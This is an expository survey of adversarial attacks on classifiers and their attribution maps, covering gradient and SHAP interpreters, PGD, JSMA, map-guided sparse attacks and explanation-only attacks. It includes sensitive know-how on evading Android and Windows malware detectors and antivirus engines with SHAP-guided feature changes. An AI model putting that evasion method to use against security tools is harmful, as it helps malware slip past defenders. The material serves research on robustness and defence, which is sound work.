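# Adversarial examples that change a classifier's prediction but keep its explanation similar

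## Classifiers, attribution maps and the ways to attack them

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a program file, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers now also output an attribution map, an array that scores each pixel or feature of the input by its importance to the decision. A doctor can use the map to check which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a security analyst can use it to look for signs of tampering.

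An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier err. The alteration usually disturbs the attribution map too, so some researchers have proposed using the map to detect these inputs. This defense fails if an attacker can change the prediction without changing the map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented ADV², the first attack designed to do this. The difficulty of such an attack depends heavily on how the map is computed, which varies greatly between attribution methods.

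### Class scores and gradient maps

The last layer of a neural network classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise because the score for "dog" went up or because the scores for other classes went down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw scores. Zhang and colleagues later took the gradient of the probability instead.

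The gradient of the class score is the list of its partial derivatives, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Each entry measures how fast the score changes as pixel $i$ changes and all the others stay put. One backward pass through the network yields the whole list. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use as a map with a linear score, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly measures the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map is

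$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

with the largest of the three values for a pixel with three colour channels. A high entry marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot, which is also what an attacker would like to know.

An interpreter is a method or model that produces such a map. A second simple interpreter, "gradient times input", multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show why this can disagree with the gradient alone. Suppose a linear model predicts future capital as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and an investor has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10),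 so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), so most of the predicted capital comes from the first. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while gradient times input describes how much each feature contributes compared with its absence.

The gradient also has a blind spot where the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) to the input:

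$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the rest, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the path approximate the integral.

Integrated gradients have a property that matters throughout the study of joint attacks. The attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

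$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The plain gradient lacks it, and gradient times input has it only if the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of map types, uses the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the same model and input but the baseline (1, 0), they give the first feature 0 and the second 1.

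### Maps from inner layers, masks and repeated queries

Class activation mapping (CAM) starts from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. That layer holds $K$ coarse grids of numbers, the feature maps $A_k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In networks of the right design, the classifier averages each grid over its $u$ cells and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with weights $w_k^c$, as the class score. CAM takes the weighted sum before the averaging, so that the positions survive:

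$$\mathrm{CAM}_i(x, c) = \frac{1}{u} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c A_{k,i} .$$

Software then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with a different final design by replacing $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score over the cells of $A_k$. It usually sets negative totals to zero.

Summing the CAM formula over all cells gives the class score, apart from any constant term in the last layer. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, therefore count CAM as complete, allowing for a scaling factor between the sum and the score. Sarpong and Commey describe the CAM family as not complete at the pixel level. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the coarse grid and the second is about the enlarged picture that a person looks at.

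Other interpreters hide parts of the input and watch the score. MASK, by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Let $m_i = 1$ mean that pixel $i$ stays and $m_i = 0$ that noise or blur replaces it, and let $\phi(x; m)$ be the resulting image. MASK solves

$$\min_{0 \le m \le 1} \; P_c\big(\phi(x; m)\big) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term charges for every pixel removed; refined versions add a term that favours smooth masks. The removed region is the attribution map. Each new input calls for a new optimisation.

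Dabkowski and Gal avoided that computation by training a second network to output a mask in a single forward pass. Zhang and colleagues call this interpreter RTS, for real-time saliency. The training objective rewards a small, smooth mask that keeps the classifier confident when it is given only the highlighted part and makes it lose confidence when it is given only the rest. After training, the mask network no longer uses the classifier. An attacker therefore has to deal with two separate networks, whereas a gradient map is computed directly from the classifier's weights.

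LIME and SHAP need nothing from the classifier except its outputs. LIME hides random subsets of features, records the score for each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the alterations closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the map. SHAP takes its rule from the Shapley value, a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Write $v(T)$ for the score when only the features in the set $T$ keep their values and reference values stand in for the others. The attribution of feature $i$, among $d$ features, is

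$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d - |T| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big],$$

the average gain from adding feature $i$, taken over all orders in which the features could arrive. The exact sum requires $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions sample. Shapley values satisfy completeness. LIME's coefficients in general do not.

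### How an attack works, and what the attacker can see

Researchers set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel, because an attacker who could change the whole image freely would prove nothing about the classifier. Some budgets instead limit the number of changed features or confine the changes to one region. These often make more sense for program files and network traffic, where many features cannot change freely.

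Within the budget, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a target class $t$ and a loss $\ell$ that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in $t$, starts from the original input $x^{(0)}$, and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon \Big( x^{(k)} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big( \nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)}, t) \big) \Big).$$

Each round moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to within that limit. In an example from Boopathy and colleagues, ten such steps with a budget of 0.02 make a network classify a photograph of a monkey as a fish. The attribution maps also change, with the one for "monkey" fading and the one for "fish" growing stronger.

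PGD needs the gradient, so it needs white-box access, which *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) defines as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a joint attack the term also covers the interpreter, and Zhang and colleagues assume full access to both the classifier and the interpreter. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and must either search by trial and error or train a substitute model on those outputs and attack the substitute. "White-box" and "black-box" also describe interpreters. LIME is a black-box interpreter because it reads only the classifier's outputs, but someone who attacks LIME may still have white-box access to the classifier.

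A classifier with two features is enough to show an attack from start to finish. Let the score be $S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, with class A the prediction if it is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (0.4, 0.5) scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the prediction is A. The attacker has a budget of 0.15. The gradient is (2, −1), so the way to lower the score is to reduce the first feature and raise the second. One full step gives (0.25, 0.65), which scores 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, and the prediction flips to B. (Any budget above 0.1 would have been enough, since each unit of budget lowers the score by 3.)

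The gradient map is identical before and after the attack, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues do, even makes the maps for A and B the same. With this interpreter, the attack preserves the explanation perfectly, though the attacker did nothing to preserve it. Gradient times input, however, changes from (0.8, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.65). It had to change, because its entries sum to the score, which fell from 0.3 to −0.15. Calling two explanations similar is therefore meaningful only for a specified interpreter.

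### Four combinations of prediction and map

An attack may keep or change the prediction, and it may keep or change the map.

| | Map stays similar | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction stays** | No attack | Explanation-only attack |
| **Prediction changes** | Joint attack | Ordinary attack, if the attacker ignores the map; joint attack, if the attacker chooses the new map |

An ordinary attack usually falls in the lower right cell because the map tends to change with the prediction, although the attacker doesn't aim for this and the linear example shows that it need not happen. An explanation-only attack changes the map but keeps the original prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, state this goal as an optimisation problem: maximise the change in the map, subject to the budget $\varepsilon$ and to an unchanged predicted class.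 The joint attack, in the lower left cell, must change the predicted class and keep the map similar.

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) use nearly the same grid in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on attacks against explanations. Their "explanation-preserving" attack alters the prediction and keeps the map, their "prediction-preserving" attack does the opposite, and their "dual" attack alters both. They set aside "prediction-only" attacks, which ignore the map, and note that preserving both outputs is not an attack. They separately classify attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. ADV² fits two of their categories because the attacker can choose the original map or any other as the target.

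Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort the field differently, and their labels can mislead a reader looking for joint attacks. Their background section uses "adversarial example" in the usual sense of an altered input that changes the prediction. In their list of the ten most common attacks on explanations, the same term means an altered input that changes the map while the prediction stays about the same. Only one of the ten entries, a "full disguise" backdoor, combines a changed prediction with a preserved map, and it requires the attacker to tamper with the model so that it reacts to a hidden trigger. ADV² does not alter the model, so it matches none of the ten definitions, yet Baniecki and Biecek list it under "adversarial example", among attacks with the opposite aim. Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme suits this subject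 better because it separates the attacker's goal from the attacker's means.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents an attack that forces a chosen label on a time series while keeping the attribution map consistent with the original class. In Noppel and Wressnegger's terms, this is an explanation-preserving attack, despite the word "dual" in the title.

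Defenders can make maps more stable, so that small changes to the input hardly alter them, and this helps against explanation-only attacks. In a joint attack, however, the attacker wants the map to stay the same, so a stable map makes the attack easier, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out. A defender could instead require the map to change visibly whenever the predicted class changes, but that would help an attacker who wants to change both.

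### When two maps count as similar

Zhang and colleagues compare maps by L1 distance, which they calculate as the absolute difference between two maps, averaged over all pixels. Because the result depends on the scale of the maps, Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores before comparing maps, so that only relative importance counts.

Intersection over union (IoU), a measure from object detection, compares the highlighted pixels of two maps. The analyst picks a threshold, treats every pixel above it as highlighted, and divides the number of pixels highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in at least one. Zhang and colleagues regard a map as plausible if its IoU with the original exceeds 0.5, a rule they also borrowed from object detection.

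The outcome can depend on the threshold. For example, a map of four pixels might have scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and its attacked version (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1), with the middle two swapped.

| Threshold | Highlighted in the original | Highlighted after the attack | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | pixels 1, 2, 3 | pixels 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | pixels 1, 2 | pixels 1, 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | pixel 1 | pixel 1 | 1.00 |

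The same pair of maps passes the 0.5 rule at a low threshold, fails it at a middle one and passes again at a high one, although the L1 distance between them stays at 0.1. An IoU reported without its threshold is therefore hard to interpret, and an attacker who knows the threshold only needs to control which pixels fall above it.

Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels and ignores their scores. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version is calculated from the differences in rank and gives 0.8 for the four-pixel maps. Kendall's version takes the number of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives 0.67. Because people mostly look at the brightest spots, Ghorbani and colleagues also count how many of the $k$ most important pixels remain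 in the top $k$. In the four-pixel example, one of the top two pixels remains when $k = 2$.

The results of these measures can depend on whether attributions are compared with their signs or by absolute value. In the linear example, the attack changed gradient times input from (0.8, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.65). With signs, the first feature ranks above the second both before and after the attack, so the ranking is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1. By absolute value, the second feature overtakes the first, so the ranking reverses and the correlation is −1.

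Structural similarity (SSIM) comes closer to what a viewer notices. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ window by window, using their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The four-pixel maps, treated as a single window, score about 0.88. Noppel and Wressnegger mention SSIM as a way to judge whether a change to the input is visible, and the same formula applies to a pair of maps.

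All of these measures leave open which maps to compare. An interpreter can draw a map for any class, and after a successful attack two classes are of interest: the original class $y$ and the attacker's class $y'$. Boopathy and colleagues found that an attacker who holds the map for $y$ steady may still leave a large change in the map for $y'$, which an analyst who checks only $y$ will miss. They therefore average the L1 change over both,

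$$D(x, x^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \lVert I(x,y) - I(x^*,y) \rVert_1 + \lVert I(x,y') - I(x^*,y') \rVert_1 \Big),$$

where $I(x,c)$ is the map of input $x$ for class $c$ and $x^*$ is the altered input. For complete maps they proved that this two-class discrepancy cannot fall below half the classification margin, the lead of $y$ over $y'$ on the original input.

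## Using maps to choose which pixels or features to change, 2015 to 2026

An attacker who wants to alter only a few pixels can use an attribution map to choose them. These map-guided attacks appeared in 2015, three years before ADV². They do not constrain the map the interpreter produces afterwards.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the table of all partial derivatives $\partial S_j / \partial x_i$, with one entry for each class $j$ and each pixel $i$. Once the attacker has picked a target class $t$, two numbers per pixel matter:

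$$T_i = \frac{\partial S_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad O_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial S_j(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If pixel $i$ gets brighter, the target's score changes at the rate $T_i$, and the summed scores of all the other classes change at the rate $O_i$. The adversarial saliency score is

$$A_i(x,t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_i < 0 \text{ or } O_i > 0, \\ T_i \, |O_i| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

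The first sign condition excludes any pixel that would lower the target's score. The second excludes any pixel that would raise the other classes' combined score, because one of them could then still score higher than the target even if the target's score rose. Among the remaining pixels, the product favours those that strongly raise the target's score and strongly lower the others' combined score. Reversing both conditions gives a score that ranks pixels for darkening.

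Papernot and colleagues differentiate the class scores rather than the probabilities because the softmax produces extreme derivatives. This also keeps the two conditions distinct. Probabilities add up to 1, so using them would make $O_i$ equal to $-T_i$. The second condition would then repeat the first, and the score would simplify to $T_i^2$.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels. It adds the two pixels' $T$ values and their $O$ values, then applies the conditions to the sums. In an example from the paper, one pixel has $T = 5$ and $O = 0.1$, so it fails the second condition. Another has $T = -0.5$ and $O = -6$, so it fails the first. Together they have $T = 4.5$ and $O = -5.9$, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 26.55. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), which develops later variants, also treats the single-pixel score as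 too strict.

The attack then runs as a greedy loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best. A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs at the start.
3. Raise both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the classifier now predicts the target class, if the attack has used up its allowance of pixels, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

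The loop never undoes a change, so an early poor choice stays in the image.

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network based on the LeNet design. They tried to make the network classify each of 30,000 images as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. When the attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of attempts succeeded, and these changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest, which is plausible for an attack that can only add ink. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in 64.7% of attempts. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small network without defences. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) credits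 JSMA as the first attack designed to limit the number of changed features.

The adversarial saliency map ranks pixels by how much changing them would help produce a chosen wrong class, so each target class has its own ranking. Despite its name, it doesn't explain the current prediction. For example, a black background pixel in an image of a handwritten 3 has a value of zero, so gradient times input gives it a score of zero. But if brightening that pixel would help close the 3 into an 8, its adversarial saliency for the target 8 can be high. A white pixel in the middle of a stroke may be vital to the prediction "3" but useless to this attack, because it can't get any brighter. Papernot and colleagues showed the target's role by starting the loop from a completely black image, which contains no digit to explain. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels that the loop switched on formed a recognisable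 digit.

### Attacks that mask the gradient

JSMA recomputes its scores after every pair, which is expensive on large images. A cheaper approach is to compute one map, turn it into a mask, and run an ordinary gradient attack inside the mask. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, use integrated gradients for the map. Let $B_i = 1$ for pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold and $B_i = 0$ for the rest. The one-step version of the attack is

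$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, B \odot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss for the correct class $y$. The sign is positive because this attacker wants the loss to rise, without aiming for any particular wrong class.

A single small step of size $\varepsilon$ on the pixels selected by a mask $B$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i B_i\,|\partial \ell / \partial x_i|$. For a fixed number of pixels, the best mask therefore selects those where the loss gradient is largest in absolute value. Integrated gradients and other explanations are substitutes for this ranking, and they can be poor ones when they give a high score to a pixel whose gradient is near zero.

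Hu and colleagues reduced the share of pixels an attack could change from 100% to 40%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the success rate of 60-step PGD fell only from 99.87% to 98.64%, and that of the one-step attack fell from 84.36% to 76.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, the success rate of 60-step PGD fell from 89.11% to 83.11%. Choosing pixels with the map raised the classifier's loss more than choosing them at random, at every mask size. This shows that the map helps, but the loss doesn't measure how many more predictions the attack changed. An attack that can change 40% of an image's pixels also isn't very sparse.

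The mask need not be all or nothing. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, attack detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-generated images that pass for real ones. One part of their method, saliency-guided PGD, first computes the map $M = |\nabla_x \ell(x, y)|$ on the original image and then repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)}, y)\big) \odot M .$$

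The step size varies from pixel to pixel, unlike in standard PGD. The sign of the current gradient sets the direction and the original map $M$ sets the distance, so a pixel with twice the saliency moves twice as far. In the first round, $M$ is the size of the gradient, so multiplying it by the sign gives the gradient itself, and the update is plain gradient ascent. Later updates differ from gradient ascent because the gradient changes but $M$ does not. The multiplication by $M$ has to come after the sign is taken, because positive weights applied earlier would have no effect.

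Ho and colleagues treated the detector under attack as a black box and calculated their updates on substitute models. On its own, saliency-guided PGD fooled the two target detectors with 43.8% and 35.1% of the images. Their other attack, which does not use a map, reached 98.2% and 97.6%. Saliency-guided PGD kept the images closer to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 82.1 against 67.5 on a scale of 100. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map, because the stronger attack also differs in using momentum, random resizing, several substitute models at once and a search for the smallest sufficient budget.

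Attackers can also take the mask from a model's attention scores, which measure how heavily the model relies on each image patch. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this against models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. One version weights the gradient by attention, and another keeps the gradient only in the highest-scoring patches.

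Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, tested a much sparser attack, running PGD on only the top 5% of pixels in each map, about 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Most maps show sensitivity, meaning how much the output reacts to a small change. Their own interpreter, SEAMS, instead searches for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, a sensitivity map highlights many berries, while SEAMS may keep one, since one is enough for the label. Trędowicz and colleagues expected pixels chosen for sufficiency to be less useful to an attacker.

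The reported experiments used 100 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with a budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and the smallest budget with reported success.

| Source of the top 5% of pixels | ViT-B/16: success | ViT-B/16: smallest budget | DeiT-III-B/16: success | DeiT-III-B/16: smallest budget |
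|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 4/255 | 56.5% | 8/255 |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 2/255 | 61.2% | 4/255 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 92.6% | 2/255 | 56.5% | 4/255 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 2/255 | 71.8% | 4/255 |
| DAVE (for vision transformers) | 92.6% | 4/255 | 62.4% | 8/255 |
| LeGrad (for vision transformers) | 90.1% | 4/255 | 65.9% | 4/255 |

Small changes to a twentieth of the pixels were enough to flip most predictions. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of map, as every method succeeded far more often against ViT-B/16 than against DeiT-III-B/16. The evidence that SEAMS selects less vulnerable pixels is weaker. It ties with SmoothGrad for the lowest success on one model, and its lead over LeGrad on the other is about four images. The percentages also can't come from 100 images, because they aren't whole numbers. They fit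 81 images for ViT-B/16 and 85 for DeiT-III-B/16. The test has no run on random pixels, so we can't tell how much the maps contributed to the success. It also leaves out the plain gradient map, which we would expect to work best for a gradient attack.

### SHAP values and features that cannot change freely

SHAP values can also set the size of each change. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, move very bright or very dark pixels by an amount proportional to the size of their SHAP values. They argue that neutralising the pixels that support the current class may not be enough, because this can leave a gap of the same shape, which the network may recognise. They therefore propose also strengthening the pixels that oppose that class. However, their printed formula moves every selected pixel towards the middle of the brightness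 range, whatever the sign of its SHAP value.

Mollard and colleagues compared the SHAP attack with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which is closely related to PGD. The SHAP attack caused more errors on animal faces (73% against 52%), human faces (98% against 69%) and MNIST (60% against 34%), but fewer on photographs of cats and dogs (89% against 98%). The researchers matched the strength of the two attacks by eye rather than using a common budget, so these gaps may partly reflect how they tuned the attacks.

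Tabular data is harder to attack because many features describe something that has to keep working. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, studied detectors of malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app contains some item, such as a permission or a network address. Removing an item could break the app, so they only allowed items to be added. They also excluded features that depend on others, such as file size, which changes whenever anything else does. Changes to Windows programs are even more restricted, since only 17 of the 2,381 features in their Windows data can change without damaging the program.

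Sun and colleagues ranked the remaining features using SHAP values calculated for a set of apps. Their score for a feature combines the range of its SHAP values with the number of apps in which its value is above average. A feature with a high score can move the predictions for many apps a long way towards "benign". As a control, they used simple statistics to choose features that were common in benign apps and rare in malicious ones, or the reverse.

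The statistical and SHAP-guided methods each changed 75 of 76,889 features. A detector built from decision trees caught 96.87% of the original malware, 76.88% of the statistically altered samples and 14.36% of the SHAP-guided ones. The SHAP-guided samples evaded three other detectors almost every time. The effect on commercial antivirus engines was smaller. Of 60 engines, an average of 33.69 flagged the original samples, 27.35 flagged the statistically altered ones and 23.31 flagged the SHAP-guided ones. Sun and colleagues describe the SHAP-guided result as bypassing 36.69 engines, but 26.31 of those had already missed the unaltered malware.

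The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) describes a test on 6,000 Windows malware samples. In the test, changes in regions with high SHAP values evaded a neural network detector significantly more often than changes in random places.

Attackers who can see only a detector's outputs can also get this kind of guidance from SHAP, as *MISLEAD* (2024) points out in its work on tabular classifiers. Sun and colleagues used samples made for one detector against others, which worked best when both detectors gave high scores to the same features. In the least successful attack, a random forest still caught 83.75% of samples made for a support vector machine, partly because 26 of the forest's 75 highest-scoring features could not be changed.

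Here too, the features that explain a decision can differ from those that flip it. Sun and colleagues compared their flipping score with SAGE, a method that ranks features by their contribution to a model's accuracy. Only 26 features appeared in the top 75 of both lists, and most of the samples that escaped detection did so through features with high flipping scores. A defender who protects the features that matter most for accuracy may therefore miss those most useful to an attacker.

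The SHAP ranking also depends on the analyst's choices. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP, which infers missing features from the known ones, can give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose a detector reads only feature 1, and feature 2 is always an exact copy of it. Each feature reveals the other's value, so conditional SHAP gives each half the credit. An attacker who relies on this map and changes only feature 2 does not change the prediction. With $m-1$ copies, the feature that the detector uses gets only $1/m$ of the credit.

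### The link between changed features and later explanations

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tested whether the map of a successfully attacked input could help an analyst find the altered features. They attacked seven malware classifiers and one digit classifier, then explained the new predictions with LIME for malware and SHAP for digits. They counted a change as counterproductive if the changed feature still supported the true class. They called a sample highly correlated if, roughly, more than half of its changes pushed towards a wrong class.

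On average, 55% of the altered samples were highly correlated and 36% of the changes were counterproductive, but the results varied widely between classifiers. On two classifiers that read the static structure of Windows files, at least 95% of the samples were highly correlated. On a random forest that used records of program behaviour, 36% of the samples were highly correlated and 61% of the changes were counterproductive, even though the attack had cut the forest's accuracy from 96% to about 19%.

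Amich and Eshete then used the explanations to guide the attack, changing only features that supported the true class. Averaged over their eight classifiers, the share of highly correlated samples rose to 81% and that of counterproductive changes fell to 16%. Accuracy under attack dropped by a further 13 percentage points. Perfectly reliable maps should have produced no counterproductive changes. LIME's linear model suits tree ensembles poorly, and SHAP values for the same digit varied by about 1% between runs, so some of the mismatch in the first experiment may come from the interpreters rather than the attacks. The attacks were also crude, with random background noise for the digits, so the 36% can't be assumed to hold for PGD. Still, an analyst can't treat the highlighted features as a list of what an attacker changed.

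### What a sparse change gains and costs in visibility

A sparse attack leaves most of the image unchanged, but it often has to change the remaining pixels a lot. JSMA sets its chosen pixels to full white. If 32 pixels go from black to white, the Euclidean length of the change is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, about the same as changing all 784 pixels by 0.2, but the sparse change looks like scattered white specks.

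Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered digits to 349 online participants. People identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, accuracy fell to 71%. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the changes, but participants only had to say whether they saw a digit and which one, and they could recognise a 7 even if they noticed specks covering it. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images, so this simple statistic could detect the changes.

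Large colour images give the attacker more pixels to change. In the test by Trędowicz and colleagues, the attack changed about 2,500 pixels by at most 3% of the brightness range each and still worked on most images. Sparse changes can therefore be inconspicuous if the classifier is fragile enough and the attacker has its gradients. In the deepfake tests by Ho and colleagues, where conditions were harder, better image similarity came with less than half the success rate.

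### Whether the map stays similar

Choosing pixels from the map does not keep the map similar, and can make it less similar. Suppose a linear classifier predicts class A when its score $S(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2.8$ is positive. If every feature is 0.5, the score is 0.7. One attacker lowers all four features by 0.1. Another uses the map to find the top feature and lowers only that one, by 0.233. Both attacks bring the score to zero, and any further decrease changes the prediction.

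| | Gradient times input | Total change in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5) | – |
| All features lowered | (1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.7 |
| Top feature lowered | (0.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |

The map's entries add up to the score plus 2.8, and the score fell by 0.7 in both cases, so the total change in the map is the same. Without the mask, every entry shrinks by a fifth and the features keep their relative importance. With the mask, only the entry for the most prominent feature changes, and that feature drops to second place. The effect is harder to predict in a deep network, because altering one pixel can change the gradient at others, and the map may shift at pixels the attacker did not change.

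In the malware experiments, SHAP-guided changes to one app took the detector's raw score from 8.31 to −0.92. Because SHAP values satisfy completeness, their sum had to fall by the same amount, and the plots by Sun and colleagues show the changed features shifting strongly towards "benign". Someone with both maps would notice this at once, but an analyst who has only the altered app sees a map that agrees with the wrong verdict.

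The update rules of these attacks do not penalise changes in the map. An attacker who needs the map to stay close to the original has to add a loss term that penalises such changes, as Zhang and colleagues did in ADV².

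## Changing the explanation while the prediction stays, 2017 to 2026

Research on explanation-only attacks began in 2017, a year before ADV², and explains why small changes to an image can alter its explanation map so much.

### Moving the map away from the original

Ghorbani and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; \hat y(x+\delta) = \hat y(x),$$

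where $I$ is the normalised map, $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $D$ measures how far the map has moved. The attack comes in three versions, each with its own $D$:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that originally mattered most.
- The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible from where it started.
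- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker picks.

The attacker runs 300 steps of PGD to raise $D$, without constraining the prediction. The attacker then discards any of the 300 resulting images that the network assigns to a different class from the original, and takes the one with the largest $D$ from the rest.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They used three interpreters: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which scores each input by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. The label never changed and the confidence hardly moved. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

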